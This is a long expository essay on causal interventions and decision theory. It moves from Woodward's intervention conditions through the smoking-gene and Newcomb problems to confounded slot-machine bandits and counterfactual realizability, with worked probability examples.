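In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward replaced the free act with a list of conditions on whatever process changes the variable. Call the variable X, the outcome Y and the process I. In the barometer case, X is the dial, Y is the storm and I is the experimenter's decision about where to set the dial. I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

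1. I causes X. The decision has to move the dial.
2. I can act as a switch, so that for some of its values X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes. The experimenter has to disconnect the dial from the works that respond to pressure.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. The trial without a dummy pill fails here.
4. I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y by a path that does not go through X. The experimenter who checks the pressure fails here, because pressure causes storms without any help from the dial.

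Woodward later loosened the requirement that an intervention switch off X's usual causes, following work by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines. They showed that an investigator can also learn from a "soft" intervention, which shifts the probabilities of X while its usual causes continue to act. For example, an experimenter could press on the barometer's needle at random moments, even if air pressure still moves it.

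An agent who observes a system and wants something from it is very likely to violate the independence condition. Anyone who cares about Y has good reason to find out what else affects Y before acting, as doctors do when they examine a patient before prescribing. Someone who cares about Y also tends to influence it in more than one way. A doctor who wants a patient to recover will prescribe the drug and probably rest and reassurance as well. So a person who knows little and doesn't care about the outcome may be a good source of interventions, unlike a well-informed person who is trying hard to achieve it.

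An experimenter who looks at the pressure before setting the dial can still be intervening, because Woodward defines an intervention relative to a particular outcome. Suppose a clerk copies the dial reading into a logbook every day and never looks out of the window, so pressure can affect the logbook only through the dial. When the experimenter matches the dial to the pressure, he intervenes on the dial with respect to the logbook but not with respect to the storm, and the correlation he finds between the dial and the logbook reflects a real effect.

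Pearl's do-operator has no such conditions. It replaces an equation whether or not any real process could do so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "setting" intervention. So the onlooker who fired rifleman A's gun only when B did not was intervening in Pearl's sense, but not in Woodward's, at least with respect to the prisoner's death, since B's rifle can kill the prisoner without A's.

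Strandin points out that the accounts also differ in how isolated the act has to be. Menzies and Price imagine an act with no causes beyond the agent. Pearl requires an act with no causes inside the modelled system. Woodward requires only that the act be unconnected with the other causes of the outcome, which is the easiest condition for a real person to satisfy. The experimenter's act can result from training or mood, which have causes of their own, provided that none of these is connected with the weather.

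Von Wright, who wanted to explain causation in terms of action, did not add this condition. He accepted that the muscle movements in an action have causes in the nervous system, and that these may have further causes outside the body. Strandin objects that, in that case, the fact that someone moved intentionally does not rule out a common cause of the movement and its supposed effect.

### Letting a coin decide

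If the experimenter sets the dial by tossing a coin, his equation changes from "dial = pressure" to "dial = coin". He can still see the pressure and may still hope for a storm, but neither the pressure nor his hope now affects the dial. As in the candle example, the coin works as an outside source even though it is in the same room, because whatever determines how it lands does not also affect the weather.

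The experimenter does have to obey the coin. Suppose that whenever it disagrees with the pressure, he tosses it once more and accepts the second result. The dial then matches the pressure on 75% of days. The probability of a storm is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625 when the dial is low and 0.275 when it is high. This difference of 0.35 is half the spurious difference of 0.7 that appears when the dial always matches the pressure.

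An experimenter's observations can also affect his choices without his noticing. Woodward describes a badly designed trial in which the patients' health subconsciously influences the experimenter's decisions about who gets the drug. His decisions are voluntary, and he might sincerely deny that he was selecting patients based on their health.

Even an experimenter who always obeys the coin needs enough tosses, because over four days a fair coin has a one in sixteen chance of matching the pressure every time. Randomisation makes the act independent of other causes of the outcome, but it doesn't stop the act from affecting the outcome by a second route, which is why the drug trial needed a dummy pill as well as a coin.

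### The price of treating agents as ordinary causes

Woodward gives human acts no special status, so on his account there can be causes in the early universe, which was too hot for atoms, without anyone having to imagine a human there. His account can even allow for cases in which no physical process would meet the conditions for an intervention. For example, the moon's position affects the tides, but any force strong enough to move the moon might also disturb the tides directly. Woodward answers that a change to the cause alone only has to be conceivable, provided that there are grounds for saying what would follow from it, as there are in Newton's theory for the moon.

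In exchange, he gives up defining causation in noncausal terms, since his conditions on interventions are themselves causal. He argues that this circularity is harmless because none of the conditions refers to whether X causes Y. To test the dial, the experimenter has to know that his hand moves it and that his choice is unrelated to the pressure. He doesn't have to know already whether the dial affects storms, and if he did, experiments could never teach anyone about causes. Despite its circularity, the account also rules out some rival views. For example, it implies that failing to water a plant can cause its death, which philosophers who think a cause must transmit energy or something similar to its effect have to deny.

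Strandin reports that Michael Baumgartner pressed the objection further. To know that his decision moves the dial, the experimenter would, by Woodward's definition, need an intervention on the decision with respect to the dial. To know that this was an intervention, he would need another, and so on without end. Saying that we simply know that coin tosses qualify doesn't explain how we found that out. Victor Gijsbers and Leon de Bruin proposed to stop the regress with a primitive notion of causing that people get from acting, which is roughly Menzies and Price's starting point.

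Strandin concludes that Woodward's account is viciously circular as a definition of causation, but that much of it still works as a theory of intervention, which describes what someone can conclude from having changed something in the right way. Similarly, Henk de Regt had accepted the circularity in a theory of testing but not in a theory of what causal claims mean. The more modest version is enough to decide whether the man at the barometer has performed an intervention, and it lets us take as known that pressure causes storms and that hands move dials.

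### Price and the tie shop

Menzies largely conceded in his 2006 review of Woodward's book, writing that many of its criticisms "strike home" and that it was better to use an openly causal notion of intervention. Price concedes less in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014). He agrees that not every free act is an intervention and that Woodward is right about the placebo, but he denies that this refutes the comparison with colour.

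Price borrows a story from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about John, who works in a tie shop. John starts by trusting how the ties look, then learns to correct his judgements of colour for unusual lighting. In Price's view, people likewise start by trusting that their acts cause whatever follows them, and later learn about placebos and about experimenters who look before they act. He finds support in Woodward's own work on psychology, which suggests that people treat their voluntary actions as interventions by default and are usually right. For example, someone in an unfamiliar house who flips a switch a few times and sees a light go on and off with it can safely conclude that the switch controls the light.

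Price also no longer offers the agency theory as a definition. He calls it "philosophical anthropology", an explanation of how creatures like us came to speak of causes. The explanation can use causal language because the creatures it describes only needed to act and did not yet need the concept of causation. This removes the circularity, but Strandin doubts that Price can avoid the debate about what causation is. In 1992 Price wrote that the asymmetry between cause and effect is, in a certain sense, not in the world, which is hard to read as a claim about language alone.

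The story seems plausible as an account of how people get the idea of a cause. But just as John has to learn which lighting to trust, the experimenter has to learn which acts to trust. Woodward's list is the best available rule for that, and it does not mention agents. The light switch also shows how much the default depends on ignorance. A visitor flips the switch at moments unrelated to anything else in the street. A resident who turns on the hall light at dusk will find that the street lamps come on at about the same time every evening. Her action is just as voluntary as the visitor's, and if she trusted it in the same way, she would believe that her switch controlled the street lamps.

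### What the coin removes

By Woodward's conditions, an investigator can tell when it is safe to leave a person's reasons out of a model. But often the reasons are what one wants to know about. Suppose a harbourmaster can hoist a flag that keeps all the boats in port, and that the boats go out whenever the flag is down. With the same weather as before, the chance that a boat gets caught in a storm on a given day depends on who decides about the flag:

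| Who decides | Share of days with the flag up | Chance of being caught in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the flag stays down | 0 | 0.45 |
| A coin | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| The harbourmaster, who hoists it when pressure is low | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The coin gives an accurate measurement of the flag's effect, which is to lower the chance from 0.45 to zero on any day it flies. The harbourmaster keeps the boats in port exactly as often as the coin does, but they are more than four times safer with him. This difference comes entirely from his checking the pressure first, so his flag is not an intervention with respect to the boats' safety. An experimenter who randomised the flag would remove its dependence on the pressure, which is what makes the harbourmaster useful.

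A modeller can still calculate the 0.05 by treating the man's habit as a policy intervention with the rule "flag up = pressure low". But Woodward's conditions do not supply that rule. Like the rule for the rifleman who wanted the prisoner dead, it might no longer describe what the man does if something else changed, for instance if the skippers began to ignore the flag.

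## The smoker and the gene: a choice that is also evidence

The harbourmaster's decision depends on the air pressure, which he checks. People's decisions can also depend on things they cannot check, such as their genes, and a choice is then evidence about its own causes. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that a gene might cause both the cancer and the urge to smoke. Evidence has since refuted this idea, but philosophers still use it as a decision problem. If the gene caused both and smoking were harmless, should someone who enjoys smoking abstain because smokers get cancer more often?

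Suppose half the population carries the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and other people with probability 0.2. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.4 and other people with probability 0.05, whether or not they smoke. It follows that 80% of smokers are carriers, against 20% of abstainers, so:

- P(cancer | smokes) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33
- P(cancer | abstains) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12
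- P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

P(cancer | do(abstain)) is also 0.225, since taking away people's cigarettes does not change their genes.

Suppose someone values the pleasure of smoking at 1 and cancer at −20. Under evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, she should choose the option with the highest expected value *given that she chooses it*. Smoking then has a value of 1 − 20 × 0.33 = −5.6 and abstaining has a value of −20 × 0.12 = −2.4, so she should abstain. Under causal decision theory, she should count only what her choice causes, so she uses the do-probabilities. Smoking then has a value of −3.5 and abstaining has a value of −4.5, so she should smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* motivates this theory by saying that a good decision aims for "the good and not just signs of the good".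 Abstaining would be a sign that the smoker is healthy, but it would not make her healthier.

### Acts and actions

Pearl distinguishes between acts and actions in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, the fourth chapter of *Causality*. An act is behaviour seen from outside, as when a doctor sees a patient light a cigarette. The doctor can predict it from the gene and treat it as evidence about the gene. An action is an option seen from inside by a person who is still deliberating, like Pearl's minister with the tax rate. For Pearl, an action is not evidence of anything, because the person has not yet settled on it. It becomes an act once she carries it out. So the doctor should use 0.33 and the smoker should use 0.225 for the same cigarette.

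In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), Pearl writes that research on structural causal models has "settled this debate" between evidential and causal decision theory. He argues that people who used ordinary conditional probabilities to make decisions would do absurd things. They would avoid the doctor, for instance, because people who see a doctor are more likely to be seriously ill. Doctors might recommend a drug to men and to women but not to patients who had not disclosed their sex.

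Pearl's lecture slides, *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, give figures for the opposite mistake. Among men, 60% recover with the drug and 70% without it. Among women, 20% recover with it and 30% without. Yet across both sexes, 50% recovered with the drug and 40% without it. Sex is the confounder, because 30 of the 40 men took the drug but only 10 of the 40 women did, and men recover more often with or without it. If the doctor gives the drug to everyone, 40% recover, and if she gives it to no one, 50% do.

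Hardly anybody would want a doctor to prescribe a drug because the patients who take it are more likely to be men. But the doctor is choosing for someone else, and her choice has no connection with the patient's sex, whereas the smoker is choosing for herself and, by hypothesis, the gene influences her choice. A structural causal model precisely defines "the probability of cancer if something made her smoke". An evidential decision theorist can accept this definition, and the figure of 0.225, but deny that it answers the smoker's question, because nothing outside the model is making her smoke. So Pearl seems to have settled what causal decision theorists should calculate, but not whether everyone should be a causal decision theorist. Five years later, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still found that authors in the field often leave key concepts vague or undefined,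 and proposed structural equations as a common foundation for both theories.

### What to condition on

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), proposed that the two camps agree about how to choose but differ over what the choice is. Both can maximise expected value given the choice, as Jeffrey recommended. The choice could be the event of smoking or a separate event, an action that brings the smoking about.

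If the action is an intervention, the modeller can give it its own variable, I, with an arrow from I to smoking and no arrows into I. The path from I to cancer is then I → smoking ← gene → cancer. Smoking is a collider on this path, so I carries no information about the gene or cancer. The probability of cancer given I = smoke is 0.225, and an evidential decision theorist who conditions on I will smoke too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same convergence from the agent's side, noting that someone who knows she is intervening will not think the original graph, with its arrow from the gene to smoking, describes her.

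Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that the probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities with a longer condition than usual. An observer learns that a statement "is true", while somebody who intervenes learns that it "has been made true". To calculate the probability of an outcome after an intervention, Huber takes its probability given the act and each setting of the background variables, then averages over the settings using their original probabilities. If the gene counts as background, the figures to average are the probabilities of cancer given smoking, which are 0.4 with the gene and 0.05 without it. An observer weights these by 0.8 and 0.2, because learning that someone smokes makes the gene more likely. Huber weights both by 0.5, because making something true doesn't change the background, and gets 0.225. The calculation requires dividing the variables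 into exogenous and endogenous, but it doesn't require a graph.

Huber concludes that the version of causal decision theory that Glymour and Meek suggested is a form of evidential decision theory. It is what evidential decision theory becomes when people use all their evidence, which often includes the fact that the decision maker brings the act about "all by herself".

This raises a technical difficulty that also matters for the agent. In a structural causal model, the background variables include whatever makes one carrier smoke and another abstain, so once all of them are specified, they determine whether a particular person smokes. If they determine that she does, the probability that she abstains is zero, and the probability of cancer given that she abstains is undefined. Huber recognises that some conditional probabilities may be undefined, and replies that one can always consult the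 structural equations. That gives an answer, but it requires replacing the equation for whether she smokes, as Pearl does, and not just conditioning.

It's also unclear when a person's evidence includes that she acted by herself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of an experiment in which people take the treatment because the experimenters pay them to, regardless of how much they care about their health. A person at her kitchen table with a packet of cigarettes may have no such payment or coin toss. She has her desire to smoke, which the gene affects.

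Suppose she isn't sure how far the gene controls her. With probability q, her choice is independent of the gene and equally likely to go either way; otherwise, the gene influences her as it does everybody else. The difference in cancer risk between smoking and abstaining then shrinks from 0.21 to 0.21 × (1 − q). An evidential decision theorist should smoke if 20 × 0.21 × (1 − q) is less than 1, so q must be above about 0.76, whereas a causal decision theorist should smoke whatever q is.

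Glymour and Meek leave open whether the agent belongs outside the model, as the source of I, or inside it, as a smoker like any other. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern argues that the answer depends on the case. Sometimes people should regard their decisions as interventions, sometimes they should regard themselves as incapable of intervening, and sometimes they should be uncertain. He argues that the answer can vary even within a single famous decision problem, depending on how one fills in the details.

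### Choosing in front of a predictor

That problem is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very successful predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both.

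Say she is right nine times out of ten. Given that you take one box, you can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Given that you take both, you can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way. The problem resembles the smoker's, with the prediction in place of the cancer.

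In Newcomb's problem, it is harder to believe that you are intervening. If your choice is an intervention, it has no connection with the prediction, so the predictor can't predict it. But she predicts other people successfully, and Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that you have no reason to think you are an exception. He suggests that interventionists who take both boxes can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of everything else in the model, and that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, you should be confident that you are *not* making a genuine choice, but ignore that and choose as if you were.

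The reply is consistent, and it may be less strange than it sounds. If the gene is going to decide for the smoker, advice about how to choose cannot help her anyway. But an evidential decision theorist can say that choosing has only ever meant deliberating, whether or not a gene influences the result. The disagreement about which option is better has become a disagreement about what a choice is, as Glymour and Meek said it would, and causal models do not settle what a choice is.

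### When an intervention is still news

Stern argues that even if the smoker is certain that her decision is an intervention, it may still give her evidence about the gene. His example concerns rain in New Orleans and air pollution in Shanghai, which we can assume have no causal connection. You know that one of two meteorologists has the chances right, but not which one. The pessimist gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, while the optimist gives them 0.4 each. Both treat the two events as independent. At first you think the meteorologists are equally likely to be right, so your probability of bad air in Shanghai is 0.6. Then you see rain in New Orleans. The pessimist is now twice as likely as the optimist to be right, so your probability of bad air rises to about 0.67.

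The same thing can happen to the smoker. Suppose she is equally likely to come from either of two populations. In one, 80% of people carry the gene, and a genuine decision is to smoke with probability 0.8. In the other, both figures are 20%. Within each population, decisions are independent of the gene. But if she decides to smoke, her decision is evidence that she comes from the population where the gene is common. The probability that she carries it is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, against 0.32 if she decides to abstain. Her risk of cancer is about 0.29 if she decides to smoke and 0.16 if she decides to abstain, even though her decision is an intervention in either population.

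Stern's remedy is to restrict what counts as a genuine choice. Just before someone decides what to do, she must have an equal chance of choosing each option. If people in both populations have a 0.5 chance of deciding to smoke, then her decision gives her no evidence about which population she comes from, and the risk is 0.225 whatever she decides.

Stern acknowledges that this may seem too strict, because people bring to their decisions dispositions that come from their genes, upbringing and personality. He recommends the view because it would solve all the problems with Glymour and Meek's argument at once, but he does not claim to have shown that it is true. The view comes close to requiring that a person making a choice be like the coin in the barometer example. In Fisher's population, a carrier smokes with probability 0.8, so if the gene's influence lasts until the moment of decision,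 on this view nobody there makes a genuine choice about smoking.

A different difficulty arises when someone learns about an effect of her choice before making it. In another of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Both smoking during pregnancy and a dangerous genetic condition can cause this. Suppose the condition has probability 0.1 and always makes a baby underweight, and that other babies are underweight with probability 0.5 if the mother smokes and 0.1 if she doesn't. Given the oracle's news, the probability of the condition is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, if she smokes, and 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, if she abstains. These figures hold even if her decision is an intervention, because the baby's weight is a collider and she already knows its value. If she conditions on everything she knows, she has a reason to take up smoking, even though it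 can't affect the baby's genes.

Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), extends Glymour and Meek's approach to "exotic" situations like this one, including some with crystal balls and time travellers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he uses the difference between interventions and counterfactuals to answer several supposed counterexamples to causal decision theory. For a counterfactual, as in the firing squad, we update on the evidence before replacing the equation. If the pregnant woman was equally likely to smoke or abstain, the oracle's news raises the probability of the genetic condition from 0.1 to 0.1/0.37, or about 0.27. After we replace the equation for smoking, that probability is the same whether she smokes or not, so she has no reason to start. This calculation still treats her choice as an intervention from outside, even though she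 has heard about its result.

The 0.27 depends on how likely she was to smoke before she decided. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) assign no probabilities to a decision maker's options. She doesn't know what she will choose when she starts deliberating, and she has already chosen by the time she finishes. On that view, she has no probability of smoking to use. She doesn't need one to compare her options, since the probability of the condition is the same for both, whatever it is.

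### A decision with effects of its own

Glymour and Meek, Hitchcock and Stern all protect causal decision theory by removing the causes of the choice. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, puts the agent back into the graph. He separates the action, such as taking a box, from the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. The decision causes the action, but it can have its own causes and can affect things other than the action.

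Spohn introduces the idea with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon, drinking can gain you nothing, so it seems that you won't drink, and that you can't intend to. Spohn thinks this wrongly assumes that you decide at noon. If you decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, so you should decide to drink and then do it.

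Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the prediction depends on your decision, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put the million in it. The decision comes before both the prediction and the action, so it doesn't have to cause anything earlier in time. Spohn therefore concludes that causal decision theorists should take one box, although he had taken the two-box side since 1976.

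One might object that people in Newcomb's problem start deliberating only when the boxes are in front of them, after the predictor has finished. Spohn replies that they may have been committed all along and may discover this by deliberating, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. It also implies that someone who finds she was committed to taking both boxes can do little about it.

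Spohn doesn't extend the same treatment to Fisher's gene. If the gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person with the desire should smoke. But he adds a perverse variant in which the *desire* causes cancer without involving cigarettes. If the desire raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.4, then with the values used above, wanting to smoke and smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 20 × 0.4 = −7, while neither wanting to smoke nor smoking has −20 × 0.05 = −1. Spohn says that a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. This advice is useful only to a person who can still decide whether to have the desire, because someone who already has it would lose the pleasure of smoking by abstaining and still face a risk of 0.4.

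Spohn's decision node has causes, but when he asks what it would be rational to decide, he treats its value as open, much as Pearl treats the action. This moves the intervention one step upstream, from the action to the decision. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) moves it again, from a physical fact about what the agent's body does to a logical fact about what her decision procedure does. If the predictor worked out what the procedure would do, the prediction also depends on that fact, and the agent again takes one box.

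### Causes relative to a decision

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, define causes in terms of a person's options. They object that nobody can recognise an intervention without already knowing some causes, a circularity that Woodward later accepted. Suppose we test whether thinking of oneself as wealthy makes a person happy by giving somebody a large sum of money and telling him that it is stolen. This is an intervention on his wealth only if he doesn't care where the money came from, because otherwise our action also affects his happiness directly.

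They take acts, consequences and states of the world as basic. A state determines what would happen under each act. For a person deciding whether to go on smoking, there are four possible states: she gets cancer only if she continues, only if she quits, in both cases or in neither. A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state the decision maker considers possible, it would have the same value whatever she chose. If Fisher had been right, the only possible states would be "cancer in both cases", with probability 0.225, and "cancer in neither", with probability 0.775. Cancer would then be unresponsive to her decision.

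The causes of an outcome with respect to a decision are then the smallest set of variables such that, in any possible state, two acts that give those variables the same values also give the outcome the same value. If the outcome is unresponsive to the decision, this set is empty. So the gene does not cause cancer with respect to the decision about smoking, but it does with respect to a decision about whether to remove the gene at conception.

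In a similar example from Heckerman and Shachter, a person's sex at birth may cause breast cancer with respect to a decision about genetic surgery at conception, but not with respect to a decision about a sex-change operation at birth. They accept that this departs from the traditional view of causation and argue that it makes causal claims more precise. Saying that the gene isn't a cause of the smoker's cancer, because she can't change it, does seem odd, but it is close to what she needs to know when deciding whether to light a cigarette.

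On this account, all causal claims get their meaning from the agent's options. Her choice does not affect the state of the world, but the definition leaves open whether it is *evidence* about that state. An observer who sees her smoke will put the probability of "cancer in both cases" at 0.33, and an evidential decision theorist will say she should do the same. Evidential decision theorists and their opponents can both accept that cancer is unresponsive to her decision.

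*Subjective Causality* (2024) shows that if a person's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, a modeller can represent her as maximising expected utility in some causal model, and can sometimes work out which one. But with only a few actions to go on, the modeller might misread an evidential decision theorist. If she enjoys smoking but abstains because smoking would be evidence about her genes, her preference looks the same as that of someone who believes smoking causes cancer.

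All these accounts also assume that the smoker can choose whether to smoke. Johnston and colleagues point out that the options people have may not match the variables in a model. They imagine an author who learns from sales data that romance sells better than science fiction. In the data, "romance" records how a bookseller classified a finished book, but the author can only decide to try to write one, and may do it badly. The author would be helped by a *precedent*, which means that other people have already done what the author can do, in the same range of circumstances, and the data include the results. Johnston and colleagues prove that precedent, together with some further assumptions and an independence observed in the data, can justify treating an action as an intervention.

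The smoker's resolution to quit may likewise fail. Suppose that her resolution is fully an intervention, but that only 30% of carriers keep such resolutions, compared with 90% of other people. When she makes it, her risk of cancer is still 0.225. If she finds a year later that she has kept it, the probability that she carries the gene is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, and her risk is about 0.14. If she is smoking again, the probability that she carries the gene is 0.35/0.4 = 0.875, and her risk is about 0.36.

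## The gambler and the slot machines: an agent who cannot see what moves him

Fisher's smoker cannot tell whether she has the gene, but she knows that she wants a cigarette. This doesn't help her choose, because the gene is just as dangerous to carriers who abstain. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino where gamblers would profit from noticing their urges. Two hidden factors determine both which of two slot machines a gambler feels like playing and which machine pays better.

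### Three winning rates

The casino has two machines, M1 and M2. Its owners have learned from watching customers that they can predict which one a gambler will choose from whether he is drunk and whether lights are blinking. A sober gambler chooses M1 when no lights are blinking and M2 when they are, and a drunk gambler does the reverse. The gamblers do not know this about themselves. Half of them are drunk and the lights blink half the time, independently, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25.

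The machines have sensors that detect drunkenness, and the owners have set a different chance of winning for each situation. The gambler's natural choice is in bold:

| Situation | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | **0.10** | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | 0.50 | **0.10** |
| Drunk, no blinking | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| Drunk, blinking | **0.20** | 0.40 |

Gamblers who play the machine they feel like playing win with probability (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15. The law requires at least 0.30. To check compliance, state inspectors recruit players on the casino floor and pay them to play a machine chosen at random. These players win with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30 on M1, and the same on M2. The casino therefore passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win at half the legal minimum rate.

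Neither set of figures gives a reason to prefer one machine. But a gambler who stops just before he pulls the lever and plays the *other* machine wins with probability (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45. Someone who could see both hidden factors would do no better, because the machine the gambler doesn't feel like playing pays out more often in every row.

With two machines, one can calculate the 0.45 without knowing anything about drunkenness or lights. Half the gamblers feel like playing M2. When the inspectors send everybody to M2, this half wins with probability 0.15, as usual. The other half must win with a probability q such that 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q = 0.30, so q is 0.45. With three machines, the same calculation gives only an average over the gamblers who would have preferred M1 or M3. To separate these two groups, an experimenter has to interrupt each gambler, write down which machine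 he was about to play, and only then assign him a machine at random.

### Players that use the urge

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the idea on simulated gamblers that learn by Thompson sampling, a standard method for finding which of several options pays best. The player keeps a probability distribution over each machine's winning rate, draws a value from each distribution, plays the machine with the highest draw, and updates that machine's distribution with the result. At first the draws vary widely and the player tries both machines. As evidence accumulates, it settles on the machine that seems better.

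One version of the player ignored its urge. Another learned separate winning rates for each urge. A third did this too, but began with the winning rates of gamblers who follow their urges, which anyone can collect by watching them play, so it mainly had to learn what happens when a gambler goes against his urge. It also favoured whichever option looked better early on. Each player played 1,000 rounds, and the reported results are averages over 1,000 repetitions. The results measure regret, or how much a player loses compared with someone who sees both hidden factors and always picks the better machine.

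| Player | Regret in this casino | Regret in a second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the urge | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Learns a rate for each urge | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also uses data from the casino floor | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The largest figure is about what one would expect, since a player that ignores its urge wins each round with probability 0.30 instead of 0.45, and so wins about 150 fewer rounds out of 1,000. The second casino has a different payout table. Among gamblers who follow their urges, M1 wins more often (0.40 against 0.15), but when players are sent to machines at random, M2 is slightly ahead (0.375 against 0.35). The best strategy is again to go against the urge, which wins with probability 0.45.

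Most of the improvement comes from taking the urge into account. A sceptic could say that the urge is then just another fact about the situation, like the time of day, and that "contextual" learning methods already use such facts. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl answer in a footnote that deciding which facts a learner can safely use takes causal knowledge. In Stern's example, using the baby's weight gave the pregnant woman a spurious reason to smoke. In the simulation, though, the researchers had already made this decision for the contextual player by including the urge in its input. They also supplied the urge without error, whereas a real gambler would have to recognise what he was about to do before doing it.

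### Splitting the choice in two

An ordinary causal model of the casino has one variable for the gambler's choice. When the inspectors intervene, they replace its equation, and the information contained in the urge disappears with it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, keep that information by using two variables. With D for drunk, B for blinking and Y for winning, the equations are:

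- X′ = f(D, B)
- X = π(X′)
- Y = g(X, D, B)

X′ is the gambler's *intended* choice, which has causes inside the system like any other variable. X is the *executed* choice, the machine he plays. The rule π connects them, and the modeller can set it to "play what you feel like", "play the other one" or "toss a coin". Since π can ignore X′, the best π does at least as well as the best rule that leaves X′ out. The two do equally well if no hidden factor affects both X′ and the payout.

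Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee apply this to automation. A system that takes over restocking decisions from a shop manager may lose useful information if the manager's inclinations reflect something the system cannot observe. Using the manager's intended decision as an input preserves that information, even if the system then does the opposite.

A gambler needs to know his chance of winning if he played x, given that he is inclined to play x′. This is E(Yₓ | X = x′), where X is the single choice variable of the ordinary model. It is a counterfactual because the condition describes what he does when he follows his urge, while the outcome belongs to a case where he may not. The calculation has the same three steps as in the firing squad. If he feels like playing M1, he is equally likely to be sober with no blinking or drunk with blinking. If his choice is then set to M2, his chance of winning is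 (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45. Unlike the question about the dead prisoner, this one comes up before he acts, because he feels the urge before he pulls the lever.

In the split model, the same 0.45 is an ordinary conditional probability, the chance of winning given that X′ is M1 and X is M2. So the question looks counterfactual partly because the ordinary model uses one variable for two events.

Splitting the smoker's choice into an inclination and a final decision brings evidential and causal decision theory closer together. Suppose the gene affects her behaviour only through an inclination that she notices, and her final decision carries no further information about the gene. If she is inclined to smoke, her risk of cancer is 0.33 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is still worth −5.6 to her, but abstaining is now worth −6.6 instead of −2.4, so an evidential decision theorist who takes the inclination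 into account will smoke, as a causal decision theorist would.

### Which counterfactuals an experimenter can sample

Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, held that no experiment can combine someone's natural choice with a contrary action, because it would need a situation where "the same person is both given and not given treatment". This difficulty does not arise in the casino, because a gambler can feel like playing M1 and then play M2 without ever having played M1.

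In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out how far the method extends. They start from the physical limit that a unit, such as one patient or one round at a slot machine, can go through each mechanism only once. Giving a patient an antidote and then a different drug does not repeat the experiment, because the patient may have changed. Ordinary randomisation replaces the mechanism that produces the choice, whereas their counterfactual randomisation lets that mechanism run and records the result, but passes a different value to the mechanisms that depend on the choice.

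An experimenter may be able to pass different values to different mechanisms. In one example, auditors want to know whether software that issues speeding tickets from camera footage is biased by a car's colour. They recolour a blue car red in the video, so the software processes a red car although the pedestrians and other drivers reacted to a blue one.

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that an experimenter with every power of this kind can sample a combination of events exactly when it does not require the same variable under two different conditions. The variables further up the graph that the events depend on must meet this condition too. For example, the experimenter can sample "he feels like playing M1 and wins on M2" because it needs the choice mechanism once and the payout mechanism once. But the experimenter cannot sample "he played M1 and lost, and would have won on M2", which needs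 the payout mechanism twice in the same round. For the same reason, the experimenter cannot determine by sampling whether the treatment killed Joe or whether the prisoner would have lived had A held his fire.

These results divide counterfactuals into those that experiments can measure directly and those that always require assumptions about the mechanisms. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, put the measurable ones in their own layers, between interventions and the remaining counterfactuals. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, study what else one can infer with such measurements.

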